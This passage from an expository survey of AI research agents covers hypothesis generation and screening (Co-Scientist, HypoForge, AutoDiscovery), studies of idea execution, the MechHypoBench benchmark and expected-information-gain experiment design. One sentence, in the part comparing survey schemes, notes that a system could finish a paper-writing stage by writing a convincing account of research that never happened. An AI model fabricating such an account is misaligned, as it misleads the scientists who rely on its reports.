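The difference was the length of a wire. Someone with only a circuit diagram would put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a long lead up to the top electrode. The long lead had too much inductance, which slows changes in current, so the laser would not work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame that held the capacitor near the electrode, which kept the lead short.

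Collins argues that all knowledge includes tacit rules, and that some may be impossible to put into words even in principle. The laser example supports a weaker claim, that papers can omit rules that could be written down. The rule about the lead fits in a sentence, but the articles left it out because their writers and readers did not realise that it mattered. This still matters for automated research, because an agent that gets its procedures from papers will inherit such gaps.

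### The cycle as a plan or a norm

Builders of automated systems can reasonably reply that the cycle can help engineers organise a system and give scientists a standard to aim for, whether or not anyone has ever worked that way.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a successor to The AI Scientist that uses a division of this kind as an engineering plan. The system has eight steps: drafting the task, generating ideas, planning, running experiments in an isolated environment, collecting results, building comparison experiments, further analysis and writing a report. A controller manages several agents in parallel and checks the work at each stage against a rubric. The steps are meant to give the engineer places to put checks, so they don't have to match human research. Queen and colleagues get a similar benefit by organising DiscoveryAgent's work by hypothesis, which lets scientists direct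 a project without reading tens of thousands of lines of code.

The case for the cycle as a norm is also strong. If researchers state their hypothesis before they see the data, as they do when they preregister a clinical trial, they cannot quietly choose one that fits the results. Evidence that scientists often fail to state their hypothesis first is a reason to have the norm.

But the engineering argument needs its own evidence that systems organised around the cycle perform better than other systems. So far this evidence is limited. DiscoveryAgent did only slightly better than an ordinary coding agent on variable stars, and part of SHELDON's larger gain came from its map of observations, which is not part of the three-phase scheme.

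The reply also fails if builders go back to treating the plan as a description of science. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls the scientific method "itself a closed loop" and gives this as one reason why research is an ideal setting for agents that work through code. The history of electromagnetism counts against that description. A related mistake is to assume that a system can do research because it has a component for every phase. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) distinguishes covering more of the workflow from doing reliable autonomous research.

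The cycle fails as a rule for research when researchers lack the concepts they need. If physicists in 1820 had had to state a refutable hypothesis before experimenting, they would probably have framed it in terms of attraction and repulsion. A better rule would allow exploration but require researchers to say which experiments were exploratory and which were tests.

### Two more spaces to search

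Another response is to make room for new concepts within the model. Schunn and Klahr did this in 1995, after watching people solve a harder version of the BigTrak problem. In their computer game, MilkTruck, a delivery truck follows a program of up to 14 steps. Each step sends it to one of six houses to do one of five things, such as deliver milk or sound the horn. More than 100 undergraduates tried to find out what a mystery command, δ, did.

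The command took a number N, a black or white triangle, and one of two Greek letters. It sorted the last N steps of the program by house or by item, depending on the letter, and in increasing or decreasing order, depending on the triangle.

During the session, students changed how they described their results. Early on, a student might say that the third step had moved to fourth place, the fourth to fifth and the fifth to third. Later, the student would describe a similar result by saying that the last five steps were now in order of house number. Some students also began to record new features, such as how many times the driver jumped up and down at the end.

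Their experiments changed as well. At first they wrote short programs without much thought. Later they developed types of experiment that they could reuse, such as a series of five programs that differed only in the value of N. Schunn and Klahr concluded that the original two spaces were really four:

- The data representation space contains the features people can use to describe results.
- The hypothesis space contains claims about causes, stated in terms of those features.
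- The experimental paradigm space contains types of experiment, each of which specifies what to vary and what to keep constant.
- The experiment space contains the particular settings for an experiment of the chosen type.

Part of the argument for this split is that people seem to search the new spaces differently. Students found new representations by noticing what stayed the same, drawing analogies, or trying features one by one. They usually created a new paradigm to test a hypothesis, because they wanted an experiment that would bring out a particular feature. They also adapted earlier paradigms, or worked out why an experiment had given an ambiguous result and designed a type of experiment that would avoid the problem.

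The split also makes each search smaller. With six houses and five actions, every step in MilkTruck has 30 options, so there are 30¹⁴, or about 5 × 10²⁰, possible 14-step programs. A student who decides to keep the program fixed and change only N has six options. But Schunn and Klahr had not yet implemented the full model as a program, so they could not show that it would make discovery manageable for a machine.

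Ampère's swimmer is a new data representation in this sense. Adam could not have invented anything similar, because people had decided in advance what it would measure and how. The three-phase scheme partly covers new paradigms, since an agent can revise its experimental design, but it has no obvious place for a change in the terms used to describe the data. Such a change could happen during analysis, but it may also determine which hypotheses the agent can propose.

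### Three, four or six parts

Surveys of AI research systems divide the work in different ways. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four stages, the first three of which largely match the three phases. In the fourth, the system combines evidence from several experiments, has agents criticise the conclusions, checks whether the results are reproducible, and uses its record of successes and failures to improve its strategy. A major difficulty is that related experiments may be months or years apart, and existing memory systems are poor at tracking how one led to another.

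Wei and colleagues also allow agents to skip or reorder stages, so their scheme fits cases like Ampère's better. The scheme is also harder to test, because it is compatible with almost any sequence of work.

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides research into six stages. It separates literature review from idea generation, splits experiments into preparation and execution, and ends with two stages for writing. Its summary of the research loop includes analysis, but none of the six stages is dedicated to it. Because the last stage produces a publishable paper, a system could complete it by writing a convincing account of a process that never took place, a problem that Medawar's talk helps explain.

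Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, published in December, combine the stages of research with levels of AI autonomy in a grid. Such a grid can distinguish a system that covers every stage under close supervision from one that handles a single stage on its own, but it does not measure the quality of the science. King notes that on his own scale of 0 to 5, a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

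| Scheme | Parts | Main addition to the three phases |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Hypothesis discovery; experimental design and execution; result analysis and refinement | None (the basis for comparison) |
| Wei and colleagues | Observation and hypothesis generation; experimental planning and execution; data and result analysis; synthesis, validation and evolution | Combining evidence across experiments and learning from past projects |
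| Tie and colleagues | Literature review; idea generation; experimental preparation; experimental execution; scientific writing; paper generation | Separate stages for reading and writing |
| Guo, Di and colleagues | Stages of research combined with levels of autonomy | How much the AI leads at each stage |

The three-part version is useful for measuring how well agents perform because each phase produces something a person can inspect: a hypothesis, a set of data or a finding. The finer divisions are more useful for locating a fault inside a particular system.

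### What the three phases leave out

The cycle begins after someone has chosen a problem. King includes the ability to identify important problems only at Level 5. Guo, Di and colleagues expect people to remain central to framing problems even as AI takes over more of the exploration and execution.

The history of electromagnetism shows how much can happen before researchers form a hypothesis. Faraday's attempt to write a survey of the field led him to discover that a magnet and a current-carrying wire can make each other rotate. He had unlimited access to one of the best-equipped laboratories of his time, while Ampère had no easy access to equipment and was hurrying to stay ahead of rivals. Steinle points out that some experiments, however interesting, never take place because nobody has the resources.

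Automated research also produces few new instruments, since the tools that agents create in the second phase are software. Wei and colleagues leave the invention of scientific instruments to a future level of AI, which would also create new methods and theories. They express its goal as choosing a framework f that maximises the expected value of Φ(f), where Φ represents the power and scope of the new questions that f makes possible. Until someone can measure Φ, this goal cannot guide a system's search. The lack of new instruments may matter less often than it seems to, though, because new experimental paradigms are typically new ways of using existing instruments, as Schunn and Klahr note.

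Finally, scientists have to persuade one another. This was easy with the TEA laser, because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. It was much harder in the search for gravitational waves, which Collins also studied. In the 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber built detectors and claimed to have found the waves. Other scientists could not judge a detector by whether it registered waves, because they did not know whether there were any to register. Repeating the experiment did not settle the dispute, because they disagreed about what counted as a proper repetition.

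According to Collins, Weber's critics prevailed by getting others to agree that he had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling. Collins compares this to a social agreement. A physicist might answer that people agreed because the mistakes were real, and Collins's account doesn't rule that out. But Weber could not have resolved the dispute by repeating the cycle himself, because the other scientists did not trust the detector that produced his data.

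## Hypothesis discovery: finding and filtering ideas worth testing

Once someone has chosen a problem, an agent extracts knowledge, generates hypotheses and screens them. The main difficulty is that the ideas have not been tested yet. *HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that tests hypotheses can improve by learning from the results, but a program that generates them has no such signal and must rely on comparison and criticism. Much of the research on this phase tries to find a good substitute for test results.

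### Extracting what others already know

Older extraction software used one program to mark the names of things in a text, such as genes and diseases, and another to identify the relations between them. Together they built a knowledge graph, a network in which each node is a thing and each link is a relation, such as "this gene encodes this enzyme". A language model can read a passage and write out these facts in one step, in whatever structure the user wants.

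Zhou and colleagues describe several ways to improve on a general model. One is to train it on texts from a single field. BioBERT was trained on biomedical papers and identifies genes, chemicals and diseases more accurately than a general model. Another is to add retrieval, which lets a user trace each extracted fact to a document. Other systems can also process figures. ChemMiner extracts chemical information from diagrams, and ChartAssistant turns a published chart back into a table of numbers.

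A traceable fact can still come from an incomplete record. Better extraction would have kept Adam from wrongly treating six questions as open, but it could not have supplied the rule missing from the articles on the TEA laser.

### Four ways to generate hypotheses

He and Chen (2025), in *From Reasoning to Learning*, define the generation task formally. Given observations o₁ to oₙ, the system must find a hypothesis h such that

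h ⊨ o₁ ∧ o₂ ∧ … ∧ oₙ

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so if h is true, all the observations must be true. This requirement is too strict for much of science, because "smoking causes lung cancer" does not entail that any particular smoker will get it. It is also too lenient, because a statement that merely repeats the observations entails them without explaining anything. A generator therefore needs further criteria for a good hypothesis.

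The simplest method is direct prompting. The user describes the background and asks for a hypothesis, which the model generates from what it learned in training. The prompt may include examples that pair earlier observations with the hypotheses people drew from them. He and Chen report a biomedical study in which adding examples made the hypotheses more often correct but less novel. Prompting requires few resources, but the output may be a known fact presented as new, or a plausible claim that is false. One remedy is to add prompts that check the hypothesis. A pipeline by Yang and colleagues uses one prompt to generate a hypothesis and four to check that it is consistent, general, non-trivial and not copied from the source.

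A second method grounds the model in outside knowledge. A system by Hu and colleagues starts from one paper, searches for related work, and then repeatedly generates and criticises ideas, retrieving more papers as it goes. Other systems use a knowledge graph, which makes it easier to find two things that share a neighbour but have no direct link, as fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome once did. Zhou and colleagues describe a project that built a graph of causes and effects from more than 43,000 psychology articles. Its hypotheses about well-being matched those of experts for novelty and beat those of a language model working alone, but the comparison did not measure how many of them were true.

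In a multi-agent system, some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The agents may run on different models, or on one model with different instructions. One such system, AstroAgents, interprets chemical data bearing on the origin of life, and expert reviewers judged more than 30 per cent of its hypotheses plausible. Critics that run on the same model as the proposer may make the same mistakes, which is one reason to use different models.

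Evolutionary search is modeled on breeding. The system scores each hypothesis in a starting population with a fitness function, keeps the best, changes some of them (mutation), merges others (recombination), and repeats. In MolLEO the hypotheses are molecules, and a language model makes the changes according to written instructions and the properties the user wants. MOOSE-Chem evolves hypotheses written in words by trying different ways to combine a research background with "inspirations" from other work. It was tested on 51 chemistry papers from 2024, which experts had split into background, inspiration and hypothesis. A computer can often calculate a property of a molecule, but the fitness of a verbal hypothesis usually depends on a model's judgment.

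### One round of Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist combines these methods. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) announced the first version, built on Gemini 2.0, in February 2025. *Nature* published the later account on 19 May 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026).

Suppose a scientist asks which approved drugs might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. A supervisor agent breaks this goal into tasks and runs the other agents in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) explains what each of them does:

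1. The generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature and data.
2. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps the system cover a wider range.
3. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
4. The ranking agent holds a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses.
5. The evolution agent refines and combines the winners.
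6. The meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, and eventually writes the proposal that the scientist reads.

According to the DeepLearning.AI article *AI co-scientist an agent that generates research hypotheses aiding drug discovery*, the meta-review agent also sends its findings back to the reflection and generation agents so that proposals in later rounds avoid faults common in earlier ones.

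The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard version, if hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E_A is A's expected score, and K scales the change. Suppose A has a rating of 1,400, B has 1,200, and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.76, so a win adds about 8 points and a loss subtracts about 24. An upset changes the ratings more than an expected result.

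A language model judges the debates, so a high rating means that a hypothesis does well in that model's judgment, whereas a chess rating is based on games decided by the rules. Google DeepMind reports that most of the computation goes into checking claims against the literature and data, including ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins. These checks can expose a false premise but can't establish that a new idea is true.

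Google and its collaborators tested some of the proposals in the laboratory. In the leukaemia project, experts received the 30 highest-ranked proposals and chose five drugs to test, three of which killed leukaemia cells. In a project on liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, experts chose three of the top 15 proposals, and two of the drugs significantly inhibited the fibrosis. Google Cloud's *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026) states only that experiments validated the fibrosis hypotheses, without giving the count.

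Across both projects, experts discarded 37 of the 45 proposals, and five of the eight that were tested succeeded. That is a good rate for early drug research, but the experts deserve some of the credit, and these figures don't show how much. Tests on cells in a dish are also an early stage. Two details in Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* strengthen the results. The leukaemia drugs killed cells selectively at concentrations a patient could plausibly receive, and the fibrosis tests used organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

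A third test needed no new experiment because it compared Co-Scientist's hypothesis with an existing, unpublished result. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out how certain bacteria acquire genes involved in antibiotic resistance, and Co-Scientist proposed the same mechanism. This kind of test is useful because the answer is known and the system can't look it up. But published work may still contain strong clues to the answer, and we can't tell from one success how often the system would succeed on other questions.

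### Screening by novelty, plausibility and cost

A program called SCIMON screens for novelty by comparing each idea with the existing literature and revising it until it no longer resembles earlier work. This catches close copies but is less reliable when two fields use different words for the same idea, because a known hypothesis may then look new.

Plausibility is harder to measure, and many systems use a panel of language models to judge it. *Measuring the Gap* cites research in which language models' reviews focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews did. Such a panel may therefore favour sound but unadventurous ideas.

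HypoForge turns several criteria into one score. With the symbols renamed for clarity, it is

s = f · t · v · (g · c · l · n)^(1/4)

The first three terms, each 0 or 1, record whether the hypothesis is falsifiable (f), consistent with theory (t) and verifiable with data (v). The other four range from 0 to 1 and measure empirical grounding (g), causal plausibility (c), clarity (l) and novelty (n). A hypothesis that fails any of the first three scores zero, as should the suggestion that the slow-growing yeast is "generally stressed". The rest of the formula is a geometric mean, so one very low value lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. A hypothesis that scores 0.9 on three qualities and 0.1 on novelty gets 0.52 instead of 0.70.

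A language model supplies all seven values, so the formula is only as good as that model's judgement. The condition on theory is also risky because, if applied strictly, it would discard correct hypotheses that contradict an accepted theory, and such hypotheses are among the most valuable.

Cost does not appear in the HypoForge score, but it should affect how strict the screening is. As a rough rule, a test is worth running if

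p × V > C

where p is the probability that the hypothesis is right, V is the value of finding that out, and C is the cost of the test. If a confirmed hypothesis is worth £100,000, a £50 computation makes sense even when p is as low as 1 in 2,000. A £20,000 laboratory study needs p to be above 1 in 5. The rule ignores what a negative result can teach, but it explains why a system that tests hypotheses in software can afford a loose filter. It also helps explain the appeal of approved drugs, which a laboratory can buy and which already have safety records.

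### Surprise as a guide

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) takes advantage of tests that need few resources. The system receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs a program to test it, and uses the result to choose what to explore next. It searches for results that change a language model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

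To measure the change, AutoDiscovery asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts the "true" answers, k₁. It then shows the model the experimental result, asks n more times, and gets a second count, k₂. Each set of answers becomes a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a probability θ:

before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

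Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

BS = D_KL(P(θ | result) ‖ P(θ))

AutoDiscovery counts a result as surprising only if the average of the distribution also crosses 0.5 or lands exactly on it. Suppose n is 10, and the model answers "true" eight times before the experiment and once after it. The average falls from 0.75 to 0.45, so the result counts, with a surprise of about 2.4. If the model answers "true" six times before and ten times after, the average rises from 0.58 to 0.77, so the result does not count.

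Because the second distribution includes the answers from before the experiment, the formula can miss some of the most complete reversals when a model starts out very confident. If all ten of its answers are "true" beforehand and only one of ten is afterwards, the average is still 0.55 and AutoDiscovery registers no surprise.

The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results along its branch. To choose a branch, it gives each hypothesis H the score

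(surprises at or below H) / N(H) + C √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H))

where N counts visits and C is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the search has rarely visited. With GPT-4o as the model and 500 hypotheses per dataset, this method found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search strategies across 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. It did best on 17 of them.

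What surprises GPT-4o might be obvious to a scientist, so Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with graduate training in science or engineering, who found 67 per cent of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses surprising. That fell to 21 per cent when the search instead favoured hypotheses the model called useful, 15 per cent for those it called interesting and 11 per cent for those it called surprising. Measuring how the model's answers change is therefore a much better way to find hypotheses that surprise people than asking the model directly. But people found the hypotheses from all four searches about equally interesting and useful.

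A result may also be surprising because it is wrong. Two annotators checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98 per cent of them valid and correctly programmed, so bugs are unlikely to explain the surprises there. Chance is a bigger concern when a system tests 500 hypotheses on the same data. In most of the surprises, the data failed to support something the model had predicted, and a real effect can easily go undetected in a small dataset.

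### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

Researchers more often screen ideas by asking experts, and two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University tested how well that works. In the first, from 2024, experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system retrieved papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs ideas with similar records in each round. The experts rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones.

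The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each received a random idea within a topic they preferred. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas.

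| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. The reversal itself is less certain, because none of the differences after execution is statistically significant when each idea has one average score. Si and colleagues find significant differences on excitement, effectiveness and overall score when they count every review separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent.

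Worse execution does not seem to explain the fall. The people who worked on AI ideas spent fewer hours (94 against 113), but they knew their topics slightly better, and reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The test differed from ordinary research in that participants could adjust the datasets and comparisons but not the central method, whereas a scientist who saw an idea failing would normally repair it or drop it. The study therefore measures the quality of the ideas as first written, without the refinement that the analysis phase is supposed to provide.

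Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may have better ideas. Another finding concerns human judgement, so it is less likely to become outdated. The experts' ratings before execution mostly correlated only weakly with the ratings afterwards, and AI ideas rated as more exciting even tended to lead to papers rated as less exciting. If experts in the field can't reliably tell from a proposal which ideas will work, a model trained to imitate their ratings will probably struggle too.

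### Explaining data without the literature

In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (October 2026), Xie, Long and colleagues avoid the problem of ratings by checking what a hypothesis predicts. Their benchmark, MechHypoBench, contains 300 tasks from 14 scientific fields. For each task, they turned a mechanism from a published paper into equations and used them to generate outcomes under conditions from an unrelated real dataset. They also replaced the field's technical terms so that an agent could not recall the answer from the paper.

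The agent studies part of the data and writes a hypothesis about how the outcomes arise. A separate language model, the interpreter, reads the hypothesis without seeing the data. It predicts whether an outcome will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The score is the percentage of these predictions that match the true mechanism. On hard tasks, the effect of one condition depends on the others, so predictions based on simple trends in the data are mostly wrong.

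| What the interpreter read | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| Hypothesis from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Hypothesis from AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2 | 43.8 |
| Hypothesis from Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.2 | 34.0 |
| Hypothesis from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7 | 28.8 |
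| A mismatched hypothesis | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| No hypothesis | 16.7 | 16.8 |

The high scores for the true mechanisms show that the interpreter works when it has the right content, and the bottom two rows show that it fails without it. GPT-5.6 Sol captured part of the mechanism in many tasks but scored far below a correct description in words. With the same model, AI-Scientist-v2, a system built for research, did worse than Codex, a general coding agent.

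On hard tasks, some agents scored below a mismatched hypothesis, but their low scores reflect unfinished work as well as poor hypotheses. Depending on the configuration, the general agents produced a valid answer in only 214 to 289 of the 300 tasks, and Xie and colleagues scored the rest as if the agent had written nothing. The scores therefore don't necessarily show that the agents' ideas were worse than irrelevant ones. The comparison also leaves out some newer models, such as GPT-6.

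In a follow-up on 40 tasks, agents scored 10 percentage points higher when the researchers gave them a summary of how outcomes varied across conditions, although the summary contained no new data. Telling agents to keep structured notes on their own findings added only about 2 points. The agents had evidently missed patterns in the data they already had, so they couldn't record those patterns in their notes. Even with the summaries, they scored below the true mechanisms, so turning patterns into an explanation is a separate problem.

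AutoDiscovery also did poorly. On a set of 40 tasks, it scored 27.5 on the easy ones and 27.1 on the hard ones, while Codex with the same model scored 47.1 and 35.8. AutoDiscovery searches for surprising relationships, which need not explain how an outcome arises. The benchmark tests only one source of hypotheses, because it excludes by design the literature from which Co-Scientist gets much of its material.

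### Known, narrow and untestable ideas

Restating known work is the easiest failure to explain, since language models learn from text that people have already written. One test is to compare a model's hypotheses with research published after its training data ended. *DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this in the life sciences, linking 6.3 per cent of its own system's hypotheses to later publications, compared with 2.5 per cent for GPT-6 and 2.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5. A later paper counted as a link if it supplied something relevant, such as a measurement, a comparison or a gap in the evidence, even if it did not confirm the hypothesis. The measure favours ideas that human scientists were about to pursue, so a low figure could reflect poor ideas or unusual ones.

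Narrow variety is harder to notice, because each idea may look good by itself. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of model ideas with the ideas in published papers. In the SHELDON tests, the agent that concentrated on the most probable hypothesis proposed far fewer of the true causes. Evolutionary methods can also lose variety, since a population bred from a few winners may end up as variations on one idea. Repeated revision may not add much quality either. In Zhong and colleagues' preliminary human ratings, each revision raised a hypothesis's score by an average of 0.07 for their system and 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and lowered it by 0.01 for GPT-6 Luna.

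Some hypotheses are too vague to imply a test. In the execution study, Si and colleagues had to drop one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method. A hypothesis can also be only partly vague. On hard tasks in MechHypoBench, even a true description in words scored about 15 points lower than the same mechanism with its equations, because the words left some predictions open.

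Zhong and colleagues try to prevent this by making the test part of the hypothesis. They write a hypothesis as

H = (c, π, d, a)

where c is the claim, π the plan for investigating it, d the criteria for deciding what the results mean, and a the alternative explanations. One of their examples concerns patients leaving intensive care. The claim is that some patients face a higher risk of death or readmission within 48 hours if a blood marker suggests that their kidneys are recovering while their urine output repeatedly stays low. The plan compares predictions made with and without this mismatch. The claim gains support if the mismatch adds stable information about risk, loses support if the effect fades after adjustment for other factors, and stays undecided if there are too few deaths and readmissions to tell. Among the alternatives is that doctors test some patients more often, which would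 make a mismatch easier to detect.

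## Experimental design: choosing a test that can tell hypotheses apart

Zhong and colleagues include a testing plan in each hypothesis. But most hypotheses can be tested in many ways, and some tests would give the same result whichever explanation is true. In the experiment phase, an agent therefore needs a way to compare tests before running any of them.

### How much a test can teach

Expected information gain is the average amount by which a test should reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). It measures uncertainty as entropy. If a test can have outcomes y with probabilities p(y), the entropy of its outcome Y, in bits, is

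H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it always lands heads, the entropy is zero.

The expected information gain of a test t is

EIG(t) = H(Y | t) − Σ P(h) H(Y | h, t)

where P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the test. H(Y | t) is the entropy of the outcome as things stand. The sum is the average entropy that would remain if the agent already knew which hypothesis was true, so it represents noise. Subtracting it leaves the part of the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the right hypothesis, which is the part the test can remove.

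In the earlier example of the slow-growing yeast, the agent might give nutrient shortage a probability of 0.5, faulty regulation 0.3 and failed respiration 0.2. Test A adds the nutrient to the glucose medium, and "growth" means faster growth than before. Test B moves the strain to glycerol, and "growth" means any growth at all. Test C repeats the original glucose test, and "growth" means the expected slow growth. The table gives the probability of growth under each hypothesis.

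| Test | Nutrient shortage | Faulty regulation | Failed respiration | Overall chance of growth | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: glucose plus nutrient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| B: glycerol | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.36 bits |
| C: glucose again | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 bits |

The noise is 0.47 bits in every test, because that is the entropy of an outcome with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Subtracting it from the total entropy of each test's outcome leaves 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for test A, 0.83 − 0.47 = 0.36 bits for test B, and 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 bits for test C.

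Test C will probably "succeed". Nutrient shortage predicts slow growth on glucose, and nine times in ten the agent will see it and could report a correct prediction. But the other two hypotheses predict slow growth just as strongly, so the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whether the test succeeds or fails. King makes the general point that results provide little information when every hypothesis predicts them equally well. In this example, ranking the tests by their chance of a positive result exactly reverses the right order, so an agent that looks for confirmation would choose the worst test.

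Test C can still be worth running to check the equipment. Its value in the formula is zero only because none of the three hypotheses involves a broken incubator or a contaminated medium.

The calculation is simpler if each hypothesis makes a definite prediction. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (Sverchkov and Craven, 2017) describes how Trey Ideker and colleagues used it to choose experiments on gene networks. Without noise, the gain depends only on how the predictions divide the candidate networks. It is zero if all the networks predict the same outcome and log₂ n if n networks all predict different outcomes, so one experiment on eight networks can yield up to 3 bits.

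A high gain does not always mean that a test separates explanations. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a system whose hypotheses are families of mathematical models, each with adjustable parameters. It splits the information from an experiment into two parts:

I(Y; M, Θ) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; Θ | M)

Here I is the expected information gain, M is the family and Θ denotes its parameters. A precise measurement of how much nutrient the yeast needs might provide a lot of information about Θ and none about M. The system maximises the total, which makes sense for building an accurate model, but a researcher who wants to know which explanation is right should look at I(Y; M) separately.

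The formula also needs probabilities, which a language model can supply. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested whether better-calibrated probabilities, ones that more closely match how often things turn out to be true, lead to better choices of biology experiment. They helped only when the system explicitly calculated the expected gain of each experiment and picked the highest. Even then, the advantage was clear on some sets of experiments, but the result on another was a statistical tie. A model can evidently give sensible probabilities and still use them poorly when it picks a test directly.

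### When tests have a price

If test A costs three times as much as test B, A yields 0.18 bits per unit of cost and B yields 0.36, so B ranks higher on this measure. A would rank higher if it cost less than about one and a half times as much as B.

Gain per unit of cost takes only the next test into account. King gives an ideal rule that covers the whole investigation:

V(H) = min over e of [ c(e) + Σ P(o | e, H) V(H after o) ]

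V(H) is the lowest expected cost of finding the correct hypothesis in the set H, c(e) is the cost of experiment e, and the sum runs over the experiment's possible outcomes o. V(H) is zero when H has no hypotheses left to tell apart.

The two rules can disagree. Without noise, test A always separates nutrient shortage from the other two explanations, and test B always separates failed respiration from the other two. If B costs 1 and A costs 2, starting with A has an expected total cost of 2.5, because B is then needed half the time. Starting with B has an expected total cost of 2.6, because A is then needed four times in five. A should therefore come first, even though B gives more information per unit of cost. If A costs 3, the expected total is 3.5 starting with A and 3.4 starting with B, so B comes first under both rules.

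*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out the same weakness in choosing tests one at a time. Sometimes an investigator must first run a test that yields little information to make a better one possible. For example, an agent might need to find out how much of a nutrient is toxic before it can use the nutrient to compare explanations. But finding the complete plan that uses the fewest resources is computationally intractable in general, so real systems approximate it.

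The 2004 robot scientist, Adam's predecessor, used an approximation of this kind. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison describe the procedure. For each available experiment, the program predicted the result under each remaining hypothesis, sometimes using only a sample of the hypotheses. It then estimated the expected cost of experimentation if it ran that experiment, and chose the experiment with the lowest estimate.

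Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the test of this method. The robot had eight yeast strains, each missing a different gene that yeast needs to make certain amino acids, and had to work out which reaction each gene controlled. It could add any of nine chemicals, alone or in pairs, giving 45 options per strain and 360 possible experiments. Running all of them would have taken more than 180 days. The researchers allowed five rounds because simulations suggested this was enough to identify the right reaction for most of the strains.

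*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* compares the robot's rule for choosing experiments with choosing at random and with always running the cheapest experiment left. It reports a hundredfold saving over random choice and a threefold saving over cheapest-first. The robot matched the performance of graduate students, according to Scientific American's *Robot Scientist As Effective As Humans At Lab Work*.

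Much of the hundredfold saving probably came from avoiding one expensive chemical, phosphoenolpyruvate. Its relative price was 9,375, while the other eight chemicals ranged from 10 for anthranilate to 633. If the price of a pair of chemicals is the sum of their prices, phosphoenolpyruvate accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the average price of a random experiment, so any rule that avoided it would look good compared with random choice. Cheapest-first also avoids it for as long as possible, so the threefold saving over cheapest-first is better evidence that the robot chose informative experiments.

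Even with good experiment selection, the best available answer for five of the eight genes was a set of several reactions, because the laboratory lacked the chemicals needed to tell the reactions apart.

### How language-model agents design tests

An agent that can write any protocol has far more than 360 options. Zhou and colleagues describe four ways to narrow them down: retrieval, templates, human guidance and feedback from earlier runs.

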